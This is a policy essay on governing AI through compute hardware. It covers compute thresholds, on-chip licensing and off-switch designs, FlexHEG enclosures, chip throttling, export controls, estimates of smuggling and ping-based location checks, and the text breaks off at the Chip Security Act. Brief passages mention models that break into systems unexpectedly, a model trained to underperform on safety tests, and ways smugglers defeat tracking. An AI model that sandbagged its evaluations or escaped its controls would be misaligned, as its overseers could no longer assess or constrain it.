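The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, including risk assessment and the reporting of serious incidents. It presumes that such models have high-impact capabilities, though a developer can contest this. The rule relies on developers' own figures, even though it is defined by compute and so should fit the claim that law depends on control of hardware better than any other rule in force. Ansari finds that none of the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom has set up an independent technical way to check such figures or detect unreported training runs.

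Those runs would be difficult to detect from outside. A run of 10^25 operations is a tenth the size of the licensed run worked out earlier, so 3,200 H100s drawing about four megawatts would complete it in 90 days, and a regulator is unlikely to notice that by satellite. The rule can still work for well-known developers, because they want to sell in Europe, their staff know roughly how large each run was, and a false report would expose them to penalties. The rule has little force for a developer without European customers, and better measurement of chips would not change that unless somebody in another country acted on it.

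US Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, came closer to regulating hardware. It required reports from developers on very large training runs, and reports on computing clusters with fast connections between machines and a capacity above 10^20 operations a second. It also directed cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers.

An H100 performs 10^15 operations a second, so the cluster rule applied from about 100,000 chips. A cluster of 90,000 would have been exempt, yet it could have trained a model with 10^26 operations in about 32 days. The government would have relied on the developer to report such a run. Ansari thinks the order showed that this kind of reporting was workable, but nobody tested how accurate it was when a company wanted to cheat.

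The US government revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the duty to report the clusters, although they remained in place and were as easy to count as before. This counts against the view that control of hardware is sufficient for law, but not against the view that it is only necessary, because a necessary condition can be met without the rule existing.

The White House accord of September 2026 does not mention compute in any of its dated commitments. Six companies signed it, namely Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. It originally had no deadlines. In early December the companies agreed to some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

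| What each company has agreed to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own model-safety team | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | End of December 2026 |
| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to get compliance reviewed by an independent committee of the board | End of January 2027 |

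Stan adds that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The controls are supposed to keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

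Hardware monitoring would do little to fix this. A meter on every chip could show how much training a company had done, but the dated commitments set no limit on training. The meter also couldn't show whether the internal standards were any good. The accord needs an outside body that can set a standard, and a penalty for missing it.

### Three invented cases

Real rules usually mix several weaknesses, so it helps to look at some imaginary cases that separate them.

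In one hypothetical case, a government can see every AI chip on its territory, read what each is computing, and switch any of them off, but it has no political will to restrict AI, so developers carry on as before. The government might still use the controls for other purposes. Gomes warns that a government could shut down research it disliked or harm a favoured company's competitors. A milder version of this gap between power and its use already exists in the US. Ball describes the agency that enforces chip export controls as short of money and dependent on outdated computer systems, although its work often has support from both parties. A government like this may have the legal power to control chips but too few staff to use it.

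If governments had no control over chips but every frontier developer wanted to comply, the rules would still work. Developers would report their training runs honestly, let auditors in, and delay a release when the auditors found a problem. Control of hardware is therefore not strictly necessary for law to work. Something like this voluntary compliance happens in the United Kingdom, where the AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with the developers.

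Such cooperation may not last. If each of ten developers independently has a 95% chance of keeping to the rules in a given year, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Developers that keep to the rules also have trouble proving it to each other. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, based on what the companies had disclosed. An outsider can do this without access to any chips, but cannot credit or blame a company for conduct it does not disclose. A developer that suspects a rival of secret training might want records from the rival's chips, although an auditor both companies trusted could serve as well.

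The last case is a rule against discrimination in hiring. Suppose that 1,000 men and 1,000 equally qualified women apply for jobs at a large firm, and its software selects 300 of the men and 180 of the women for interview. A regulator can work out from the firm's records that women were selected at 60% of the rate for men. The chips would have performed about as many operations if the software had selected 240 of each. Even a chip that reported exactly which model it was running would not reveal who got the interviews. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge more generally that no mechanism separates "good AI" from "bad AI".

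Ball's scheme would leave this rule to existing law, because the immunity he proposes covers tort claims but not claims under civil rights statutes. He says that if legislators wanted private regulators to handle bias as well, they would have to offer developers protection from those claims.

### Rules on scale and rules on use

The claim that law depends on control of hardware fits rules on scale much better than rules on use. It fits best when a limit on training has to bind a developer who is hiding, has little to lose or answers to another government. Such a developer will not report honestly and has no reason to fear a fine, so the state has to find the chips or keep the developer from getting them. When the same limit applies to a large company that sells openly, the company already has reasons to report accurately, and hardware records are a useful check on its reports.

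Rules on the use of AI, such as those on hiring, fraud or medical advice, mostly do not depend on control of hardware, because the evidence is in decisions and their effects. Rules on what people may do with published weights are the hardest to classify. As in the cases that favour hardware control, they must be enforced against people whom nobody has identified, but the computing involved is too small for controls on large clusters to catch. As algorithms improve, this will probably be true of more activity.

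Control of hardware also depends on law. A regulator can order an operator to disconnect its chips only if a law allows it. Gomes thinks the main obstacle to governing AI through chips is adoption, more than engineering, because manufacturers must agree to build in the mechanisms or governments must require them to. The rules also need updating. Ansari reports that the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a developer whose largest run is 10^25 operations would reach 10^26 in about 20 months. The EU can raise the compute threshold in its AI Act, but the Act contains no formula for doing so.

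Even a chip that enforced a rule by itself would need officials. In one design that Sastry and colleagues describe, the chip carries a digital licence that the regulator renews periodically, and the chip slows down or stops when the licence expires. Somebody has to decide who gets a renewal, and a company whose chips have stopped will want to appeal to a court.

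## What can be measured, licensed or switched off in a chip

An expiring licence is only one way to control a chip. A government may want to observe what hardware is doing, verify somebody's claim about it, withhold it from a buyer, limit what it can do, or stop it. Observing differs from verifying because an operator can observe its hardware by reading its own meters, but a rival government will want proof that the readings are genuine. Observing and verifying do not prevent a training run. Preventing one requires withholding the chips beforehand, or being able to limit or stop them once the owner has them.

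Ansari's April 2026 survey sorts 20 mechanisms along similar lines, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Most of the mechanisms that already work are outside the chip. The mechanisms inside it range from parts that manufacturers already ship to circuits that nobody has built.

### Records that data centres already keep

Cloud companies record each customer's chips, hours, power and network capacity for billing. Ansari describes Egan and Heim's proposal that each company add up a customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data. The licensed run of 10^26 operations calculated earlier took about 69 million chip-hours. A warning at a quarter of that total would come on day 23 of a 90-day run, early enough for a regulator to ask questions.

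Chip-hours don't show what the chips were doing. Workload classification uses software trained on past records to try to distinguish AI training from other work by power use, network traffic, and processor and memory activity. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten types of model, a figure from a 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues. That figure applies to cooperative customers, and Ansari found no systematic test on customers who disguise their work.

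Even with cooperative customers, the figure can mislead. Suppose that a cloud company runs 10,000 large jobs a month, that 100 of them are AI training, and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds:

training jobs flagged: 0.95 × 100 = 95

other jobs flagged: 0.05 × 9,900 = 495

About five flags in six would be false alarms. If half of the jobs were AI training, as they might be in a data centre built for AI, 95% of the flags would be right. A flag is therefore fairly good evidence of AI training in such a data centre, but only a reason to question the customer where few jobs are AI training.

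Electricity meters give a cruder signal. Training the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, an average of 150 kilowatts, and a climate simulation could draw the same. Ansari found no published estimate of how often other computing would be mistaken for AI training on the basis of power readings.

### Counting operations on the chip

Nvidia's H100 already has counters for operations, memory use and traffic between chips, according to a 2024 RAND report that Ansari cites. The counters exist for debugging, and the chip's firmware (its low-level software) gives access to them. Ansari considers them good enough for domestic rules on cooperative companies, but the weakest option against anyone who wants to cheat.

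A regulator's meter would also have to combine readings from many chips. At the end of the 90-day run, each of the 32,000 chips would show about 3 × 10^21 operations. The readings would be the same if 32,000 customers had each trained a small model on one chip. The meter therefore has to record which chips worked on the same model, without counting any work twice. Ansari reviewed published work and found no working version of such a meter.

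### Signed statements about what ran

Attestation can tell an outsider which software a chip was running. In the version that Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe for AI training, it works roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip at the factory.
2. When the chip starts, it checks that the manufacturer has signed its firmware.
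3. The chip and the server's main processor use their keys to sign a record of the software they have loaded.
4. A temporary key signs any code or data that the developer loads later.
5. An auditor compares the signatures with the developer's detailed logs.

The signatures are hard to fake because the keys stay in protected memory. They prove that certain software ran, but they don't prevent the developer from running other software on the same chips or on different ones. In April 2025, Nvidia's version covered only a single server, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Nvidia did not claim that it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

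A developer can also offer evidence about the training itself. Under "proof of training", it saves copies of the weights at intervals and records which data it used in between. An inspector then repeats some of the intervals to see whether they produce the saved weights. Suppose that a run has 1,000 intervals and that 50 of the records are false. Repeating ten intervals at random gives a 40% chance of finding at least one false record:

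1 − 0.95^10 = 40%

For a 90% chance, the inspector needs about 45 intervals, or 4.5% of the original computing. For a run of 10^26 operations, that is about three million chip-hours. Somebody has to pay for this computing, and it has to run on machines that both sides trust. Ansari adds that the existing methods are not yet provably secure.

Chips can attest only to things they can measure. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a paper on governing AI agents, lists operations, tokens, running time and the number of tool calls as examples. In its design, people and procedures outside the chip determine whether an agent did any harm.

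### A licence that runs out

Manufacturers already use some of the technology a licensing system needs. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the American think tank CNAS, points out that on-chip mechanisms keep unauthorised applications off iPhones and let Google check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised. The report proposes putting a security module on every high-performance AI chip for data centres. The module would stop the chip from working unless its software was up to date and, where the rules require a licence, the licence was also up to date.

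*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) gives the most detailed circuit design. The design spreads thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each controlling some essential function, such as addition or the routing of data. Each block holds an allowance of operations that starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To raise it, the block generates a random number, which the chip's owner sends to the authority that issues licences. The authority signs a licence that is valid only for that number, so nobody can reuse a licence. The block checks the signature and adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. The function stops when the allowance reaches zero.

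The chip stops unless somebody acts to keep it running. Petrie chose this design because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

In a simplified example of a licence cycle, the chip has a single allowance, measured in units of 10^18 operations. An H100 working at 40% of its top speed uses about 35 units a day. Each licence would be worth 350 units, and the owner would apply for a new one every week.

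| Day | What happens | Allowance left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The chip powers on | 0 |
| 0 | The regulator signs the first licence | 350 |
| 7 | The chip has used 245 units | 105 |
| 7 | The regulator renews the licence | 455 |
| 14 | The chip has used another 245, and the regulator refuses a renewal | 210 |
| 20 | The chip has used the rest and stops | 0 |

The refusal has no effect for six days. In that time, 32,000 such chips would perform 6.7 × 10^24 operations, two-thirds of the threshold for the EU's strictest duties. If each licence were worth 70 units, the chips could run for only two days before needing a new one, but a two-day break in communications would also stop the chips of users who had obeyed the rules. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a backup.

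Power cuts would also cause problems because they reset the allowance. If each chip had 10,000 blocks, restarting the 32,000 chips would take 320 million signed licences. An idle chip, however, keeps its allowance indefinitely. The licence in *Resourced Authority* prevents this by having an expiry date as well as a budget. Its chips enforce both limits offline, so ordinary work does not require a connection to the regulator.

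The blocks would take up little space. Petrie estimates that each needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors. Having so many blocks gives the defender an unusual advantage, because an attacker would have to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. Ansari thinks the transistor estimate leaves little room for protective circuits. But even blocks twice the size would use only about 1% of the chip's transistors, so I expect space to be a smaller problem than making such small circuits secure.

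Nobody had made or physically tested such blocks when Ansari's survey appeared. Anyone who stole the signing keys could issue unlimited licences, and destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, so the design depends on how well the authority guards the keys. Petrie leaves open who that authority should be.

RAND's 2024 report, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues, examined a simpler kind of licence. Its subtitle, as given in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, is about exempting chips with suitable safeguards from export controls. Ansari reports that under "offline licensing", a chip drops to 1% of its normal performance when its licence lapses. At that speed, the 90-day run would take almost 25 years.

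RAND's commercial precedent was Intel On Demand, a programme in which Intel sold processors and charged extra to activate some of their features. Intel has reportedly been winding the programme down, and archived its public code in November 2025, according to 3DTested's *Intel quietly shelved the contentious "pay as you go" chip licensing program*. Customers' dislike of paying twice may explain this better than any fault in the technology, but customers would have to accept a regulator's licence too.

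A firmware update to existing chips could introduce licensing much sooner than new circuits could. Petrie and Aarne think such an update may be possible, but the manufacturer would have to help, and firmware offers less protection than new circuits against someone with the chip in a laboratory.

### Limits on the links between chips

Large training runs need fast links because thousands of chips have to keep exchanging results. RAND's other mechanism, the "Fixed Set", would let a chip communicate at full speed with a set of approved partners, and only slowly with any others. The owner could still run models or do modest research on the approved set, but would struggle to join many sets into one large cluster.

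Ansari mentions a proposed limit of one gigabyte a second on communication outside the set. A modern network card carries about 100 gigabytes a second, so the limit would increase the time needed to send the weights of a one-terabyte model from ten seconds to 17 minutes. Ansari found no analysis of which speed would block frontier training without slowing scientific computing. Training methods that need much less communication also weaken the case for the limit. Ansari rates limits on cluster size, which are applied outside the chip, as fairly close to use, but limits built into the chip as speculative.

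### A sealed enclosure with its own processor

The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which David "davidad" Dalrymple first proposed. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024), on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

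*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a fuller version. A sealed enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and a small "guarantee processor", which sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can inspect the instructions and data that pass in and out, check them against a set of rules, and sign statements about the result. If sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can also destroy the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

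Guarantee processors in different enclosures can exchange signed messages, so thousands of them can support one claim about a whole training run. Suppose two states agree to a limit of 10^26 operations, and a developer in one of them uses 6 × 10^25. The devices could certify that the run stayed below the limit without giving the other state the exact figure, the model or the data, which ordinary inspectors would find hard to do.

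Firmware updates can change the rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block any chip that had not been updated for, for example, three months. With that interval, a developer could complete a 90-day training run before a new rule reached its chips, though the interval is adjustable.

FlexHEG could also require a safety test during training and halt the run if the model became too capable. But the hardware would only verify that the test was run. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to test a model whose developer has trained it to underperform.

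Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions:

| Route | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Build them into the chip or its circuit board | Best security and access to data | Takes years and can't be added to existing chips |
| Fit a separate part, such as a new network card | Other companies could make it | Easier to separate from the chip |
| Change the firmware | Faster, with no new parts | Needs the manufacturer's help |
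| Add software | Fastest | Can record what ran but can't prevent other use |

They estimate that the first route would take 3.7 to 7.9 years: one to four years to add the functions to all leading designs, then another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to drop out of frontier development. Yet they wanted FlexHEG in large-scale use by 2027, in time for the current wave of data-centre building, so they pay close attention to parts that fit existing machines.

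They guess that developers might accept a cost increase of roughly 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulation required it, and 20% with high-level political support. On the $1.1 billion of chips in the 90-day example, that is about $11 million to $220 million.

How strong the enclosure must be depends on what a state has promised. To verify what chips did in the past, it is enough that tampering leaves marks an inspector can find. To enforce a promise about future use, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone gets past the controls, because a state that changed its mind could otherwise break the seals openly and keep using the chips.

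Petrie and Aarne mention a FlexHEG prototype based on detailed power measurements, but it is far from the full system. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some variant is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security and how complex the rules can be. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, treats FlexHEG as a concept and recommends pursuing offline licensing and the Fixed Set alongside it.

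Buyers and governments would also have to trust the factory. In *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) found that no single technique gives enough protection against tampering during a chip's design and manufacture. Ansari considers tampering at these stages more important than attacks on individual chips, because a change at the factory could affect a whole production run, while even a state would find it impractical to alter thousands of finished chips one by one. Ansari would consider protection good enough if cheating cost companies and criminal groups more than complying, and if cheating by a state left evidence.

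### Slowing a chip by degrees

Most of these controls either let a chip work or stop it, apart from RAND's drop to 1%. In July 2026, Ma, Forzani and two Princeton colleagues proposed a more gradual control in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*. They are mainly concerned with an AI model that behaves suspiciously but may not be dangerous. Shutting down the chip would also stop any other work running on it, so they would slow the model to give people time to investigate.

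Some controls slow a chip through its memory system, because a processor can't calculate while it waits for data. The effect depends on whether a language model is reading the prompt or writing the reply. Cutting the L2 cache, a memory shared across the chip, to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% when reading the prompt but hardly affected writing the reply. When the cache was instead made eight times slower to respond, performance in writing the reply fell by 80%, with little change in reading the prompt.

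An 80% cut in speed makes a stage take five times as long. If a model normally needs two seconds to read a long document and eight to write its answer, the smaller memory lengthens the reading and raises the total from 10 seconds to 18, and the slower memory lengthens the writing and raises the total to 42. The chip settles at its new speed within 80,000 clock cycles, well under a thousandth of a second.

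Ma and Forzani obtained these results by simulating Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and did not build the circuits. They tested calculations used to run models, so the figures may not carry over to training. The design also needs a person or another system to decide when to slow the chip. It would appeal to a regulator because the penalty could be proportionate to the breach, such as a small slowdown for a late report.

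### Twenty mechanisms and how ready they are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as a production system or functional prototype. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to being built. The last column below marks the six that Ansari places at the core of treaty verification.

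| Mechanism | Readiness, according to Ansari | Treaty core |
|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring** | | |
| Cloud billing and usage records | Deployable | |
| Workload classification | Deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion | |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | |
| Power monitoring | Deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work | |
| On-chip operation counting | Requires R&D | Yes |
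| Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardened hardware | |
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Near-term; deployable for trade data | |
| **Verification** | | |
| Attestation of workloads | Requires R&D | |
| Proof of training | Requires R&D | Yes |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Remote attestation with licences | Near-term on commercial hardware; requires R&D against determined attackers | |
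| Approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative | |
| Physical inspection | Deployable | Yes |
| **Enforcement** | | |
| Cutting off cloud customers | Deployable | |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term outside the chip; speculative on it | |
| Hardware off-switches | Requires R&D | Yes |
| Remote slowing or disabling | Requires R&D; politically speculative | |
| Export controls | Deployable | |
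| Compute licensing | Deployable for reporting; requires R&D for enforcement by hardware | |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Deployable in part; near-term for wider controls | Yes |

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms treaties need most are the least mature. This is true of four of the six, but physical inspection and controls on chipmaking are already at least partly available. A treaty could start with these two and add on-chip checks later, though it would offer less assurance until then.

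The ratings are Ansari's own judgments, not those of a panel of engineers, and are based on a review of work published between 2022 and 2026. Where sources disagreed, Ansari took the more cautious view. Secret or proprietary work may be further along. The label "deployable" can also overstate how ready a mechanism is. Inspectors can visit a data centre, but Ansari cites an auditing framework in which Brundage and colleagues judge that the most demanding level, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

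Ansari proposes building the system in three stages. The first is domestic regulation, using cloud records, identity checks and reporting. The second is bilateral enforcement, using export controls and location tracking, and the third is a multilateral treaty that uses the on-chip mechanisms. Ansari describes each stage as a foundation for the next, but also wants governments to work on the international parts in parallel.

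The treaty stage would take six to eight years or more. CNAS estimated that leading firms could develop adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Ansari adds four years for the chips to spread widely enough, a figure credited to the same CNAS researchers. If the firms began in January 2027, the two steps would take 5.5 to 8 years and end between mid-2032 and early 2035.

Governments can require new features in chips only while a few companies in a few countries make nearly all of them, and Ansari expects that to end between 2032 and 2036. Even the fastest schedule would miss 2032, so the mechanisms may come too late. Ansari therefore advises governments to pay for the research now, and not to pass laws that assume the mechanisms already exist.

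## Export controls and the problem of knowing where chips are

The United States began restricting exports before such mechanisms were in place. Since 2022 it has forbidden the sale of the most capable AI chips to China. Tao Burga of IFP points out in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that officials have no reliable way to know where a chip ends up after the first export. The controls are the main real test of what happens when a policy extends beyond anyone's control of the hardware.

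### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the first rule on 7 October 2022. It restricted advanced chips, computers that contain them, and equipment for making them. The rule covered chips that were both fast and had very fast links to other chips. To keep selling to China, Nvidia introduced the A800 and H800, which had slower links but calculated about as fast as the chips they replaced. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap a year later by dropping the link-speed test. Nvidia then designed a slower chip for China, the H20.

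In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration extended the controls to most of the world. Its Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and China and a few others could buy none. According to *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the rule also tried to close loopholes in cloud access and prevent the theft of model weights. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, days before most companies had to comply.

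In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, so the decision reopened trade in chips similar to those the 2023 rule had cut off. Faisal (2026) explains in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that the government approves these sales case by case and that the arrangement excludes Blackwell, the next generation. The sales were supposed to weaken China's drive to make its own chips, but Tang and Tran (2026) argue in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that they help Chinese developers in the short term without weakening that drive.

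According to a Reuters report cited in *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026), about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong in late November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000.

### Estimating what smugglers hide

One estimate is that more than 450,000 chips reached China without approval in 2024 and 2025, equivalent to one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner (2026) reports this estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). If all the chips performed like H100s, they could carry out fourteen of the 90-day licensed runs described earlier at the same time. They are only about 2% of the roughly 20 million AI chips that the largest designers had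 shipped by late 2025.

Nobody counts smuggled chips directly. Court indictments and investigative journalism have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, and the chips in those schemes set a minimum. Researchers at Epoch AI and CNAS then built statistical models to estimate how much smuggling nobody has detected. Feldgoise warns that the answer depends heavily on this hidden share:

total = known chips ÷ (1 − hidden share)

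Suppose investigators know of 100,000 smuggled chips (an invented figure). The total is 200,000 if half of all smuggling is hidden, and a million if 90% is hidden. The known cases can't show which total is closer, because they include only the smuggling that somebody found. The figure of 450,000 is best read as a sign that smuggling runs to hundreds of thousands of chips.

Other evidence supports large-scale smuggling but does not narrow the number much. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate filings to trace three routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China: university purchases, shipment through Southeast Asia, and a company that imported $4.6 billion of chips and was already under US scrutiny. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into four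 stages, from buying the chips to moving them through a third country, and lists 11 tactics. It concludes that evasion is probably more common than people suspect.

Nvidia's public position has also changed. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of its Grace Blackwell systems weighs nearly two tonnes. That weight does little to prevent diversion when the systems travel as ordinary freight. On 3 December 2026 Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smuggling was happening. In *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*, Caro (2026) compares the two statements and argues that Nvidia's business never required it to know where its chips went.

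Caro's best evidence comes from Nvidia's accounts. In fiscal 2025, the company booked $23.7 billion of sales, 18% of its revenue, to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2% of its revenue came from goods shipped there. At least $21 billion of goods billed in Singapore were therefore delivered elsewhere. Many companies handle their invoices in Singapore for ordinary reasons, so this figure does not measure smuggling. But an official who relied on the invoices would not know where about 90% of these goods, by value, had gone.

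The supply chain makes chips harder to track. Nvidia's chips are mostly made and assembled outside the United States, where US police have no powers. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is another chance to divert it. BIS looks for diversion in trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, voluntary disclosures by companies and occasional checks overseas. *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), published by Reason, quotes a Reuters report that US authorities have in some cases hidden tracking devices in server shipments they considered risky. A tracker in the packaging can reveal that a single shipment was diverted, but it can't locate the server after someone unpacks it.

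BIS is also short of money and relies on outdated computers, as Ball described. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar (2026) doubts that the $450 million the administration has requested for 2027 would fully cover the shortfall. For comparison, AI Frontiers mentions a single smuggling operation that moved $300 million worth of chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months.

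### What a ping can prove

Most proposals for tracking chips rely on a ping, a short signal that a computer sends over the internet to get a reply. In ping-based location verification, a trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures how long this takes. Because the number is new each time, nobody can prepare the reply in advance.

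A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and it has to go there and back. So:

maximum distance = 200 km × round trip in milliseconds ÷ 2

A 20-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 2,000 kilometres of the server. Whether that is good enough depends on where the server is. For a server in Singapore, the fibre figure gives:

| Round trip | Chip is within | What this rules out |
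|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | All of China |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Shenzhen, but not quite the southern tip of Hainan |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Beijing and Shanghai, but not Shenzhen |
| 50 ms | 5,000 km | None of these places |

The check works in one direction only. Cables bend and network equipment adds delay, so a chip in the next building could take 50 milliseconds to reply on a bad day. A slow reply is therefore not evidence that the chip is in China. A fast one is good evidence that it isn't, because an operator can make a chip answer late but can't make a signal travel faster. (There is a small exception. Light covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond through air, so a smuggler with a dedicated radio link could beat the fibre figure. A cautious regulator would use the higher speed, and would then need round trips of about 13 milliseconds to establish what the table shows for 20.)

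Satellite positioning is more precise than timing but easier to fake. In *Location Verification for AI Chips*, another think tank, IAPS, favors timing for this reason and considers it precise enough for export controls. IAPS estimates that a software-only version would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. At the H100's launch price, $1 million would buy about 30 chips. The estimate doesn't include the cost of investigating what the system finds.

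The ping locates a chip's key, which might be separable from the chip. Someone might extract the key in a laboratory, put it in a computer in Singapore and send the chip to Shenzhen, and the replies from Singapore would still arrive on time. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by small physical peculiarities of its hardware rather than by a key. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Extracting keys from thousands of chips would be slow, so key extraction may be less useful to a large smuggling business than to a state that wants a few hundred chips.

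A more ordinary problem is that some chips don't respond to checks. Avellar points out that timing checks reveal little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, because they aren't plugged in. Diverted chips may never respond if their new owner keeps them off the public internet. Suppose that a seller has exported 100,000 chips and that 1% are out of contact on any given day because of repairs, storage or faults. A stolen batch of 200 would raise the number out of contact from 1,000 to 1,200, which wouldn't by itself prove theft. But most of the chips that weren't stolen would be back in contact within weeks, so a regulator could concentrate on those that stay out of contact for a whole quarter.

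Even a perfectly accurate location does not show who is using the chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a processor in Singapore, which could be serving a US company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. A location ping would return the same result in both cases.

### Ping or inspect

In 2026, CSET published the most thorough comparison of tracking methods. Feldgoise, with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, reviewed five categories: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation has three main types, which the table lists separately. They judged each method on whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

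| Method | Source of the evidence | Meets all four criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Somebody visits the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspection | The owner sends in hardware | No |
| Video inspection | The owner shows the hardware on camera | No |
| Inventory management tools | Software that keeps track of equipment | No |
| Satellite positioning | GPS signals | No |
| Network topology | The networks that the chip connects to | No |
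| Ping | The time a reply takes | Yes |

All the rejected methods fell short on security, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability. Avellar judges video less harshly. Video can be staged, and now generated by AI, but it is cheaper than a visit and could be a second step when a ping looks wrong.

The CSET team compared the two methods that passed by simulating more than 10 million scenarios, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. That is a strong result for a model of this kind, because the ranking doesn't depend on one favourable assumption. But every scenario is still a combination of assumptions, and no government has yet run either method across the whole export trade.

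The total number of diverted chips a programme finds also matters, as well as the cost of finding each one. Suppose a $1 million ping programme finds 50 diverted chips, and a $10 million inspection programme finds 200. The pings cost $20,000 per chip found and the inspections $50,000, but a government that paid only for pings would find only 50 chips. The CSET team takes a similar view, treating pings as the better first method and inspections as a useful supplement, especially for following up.

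Inspectors can detect missing chips by checking a small random sample, as with spot checks on training records. If 5% of the chips at a site are missing, checking 60 serial numbers at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. Knowing which site to visit is harder, and a list of chips that have stopped reporting would help.

Tracking can give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. But Feldgoise, a member of the team, acknowledges that pings have serious limitations, that no enforcement could stop smuggling completely, and that nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

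### The Chip Security Act

In May 2025 members of Congress introduced a bill to make chip sellers do this kind of checking. The original text, reproduced in ETO's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), defined a "chip security mechanism" very broadly, as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), its chairman, Brian Mast, argued that a country which exports advanced chips needs confidence that they won't end up with the Chinese military.

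Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the main duties in the March text:

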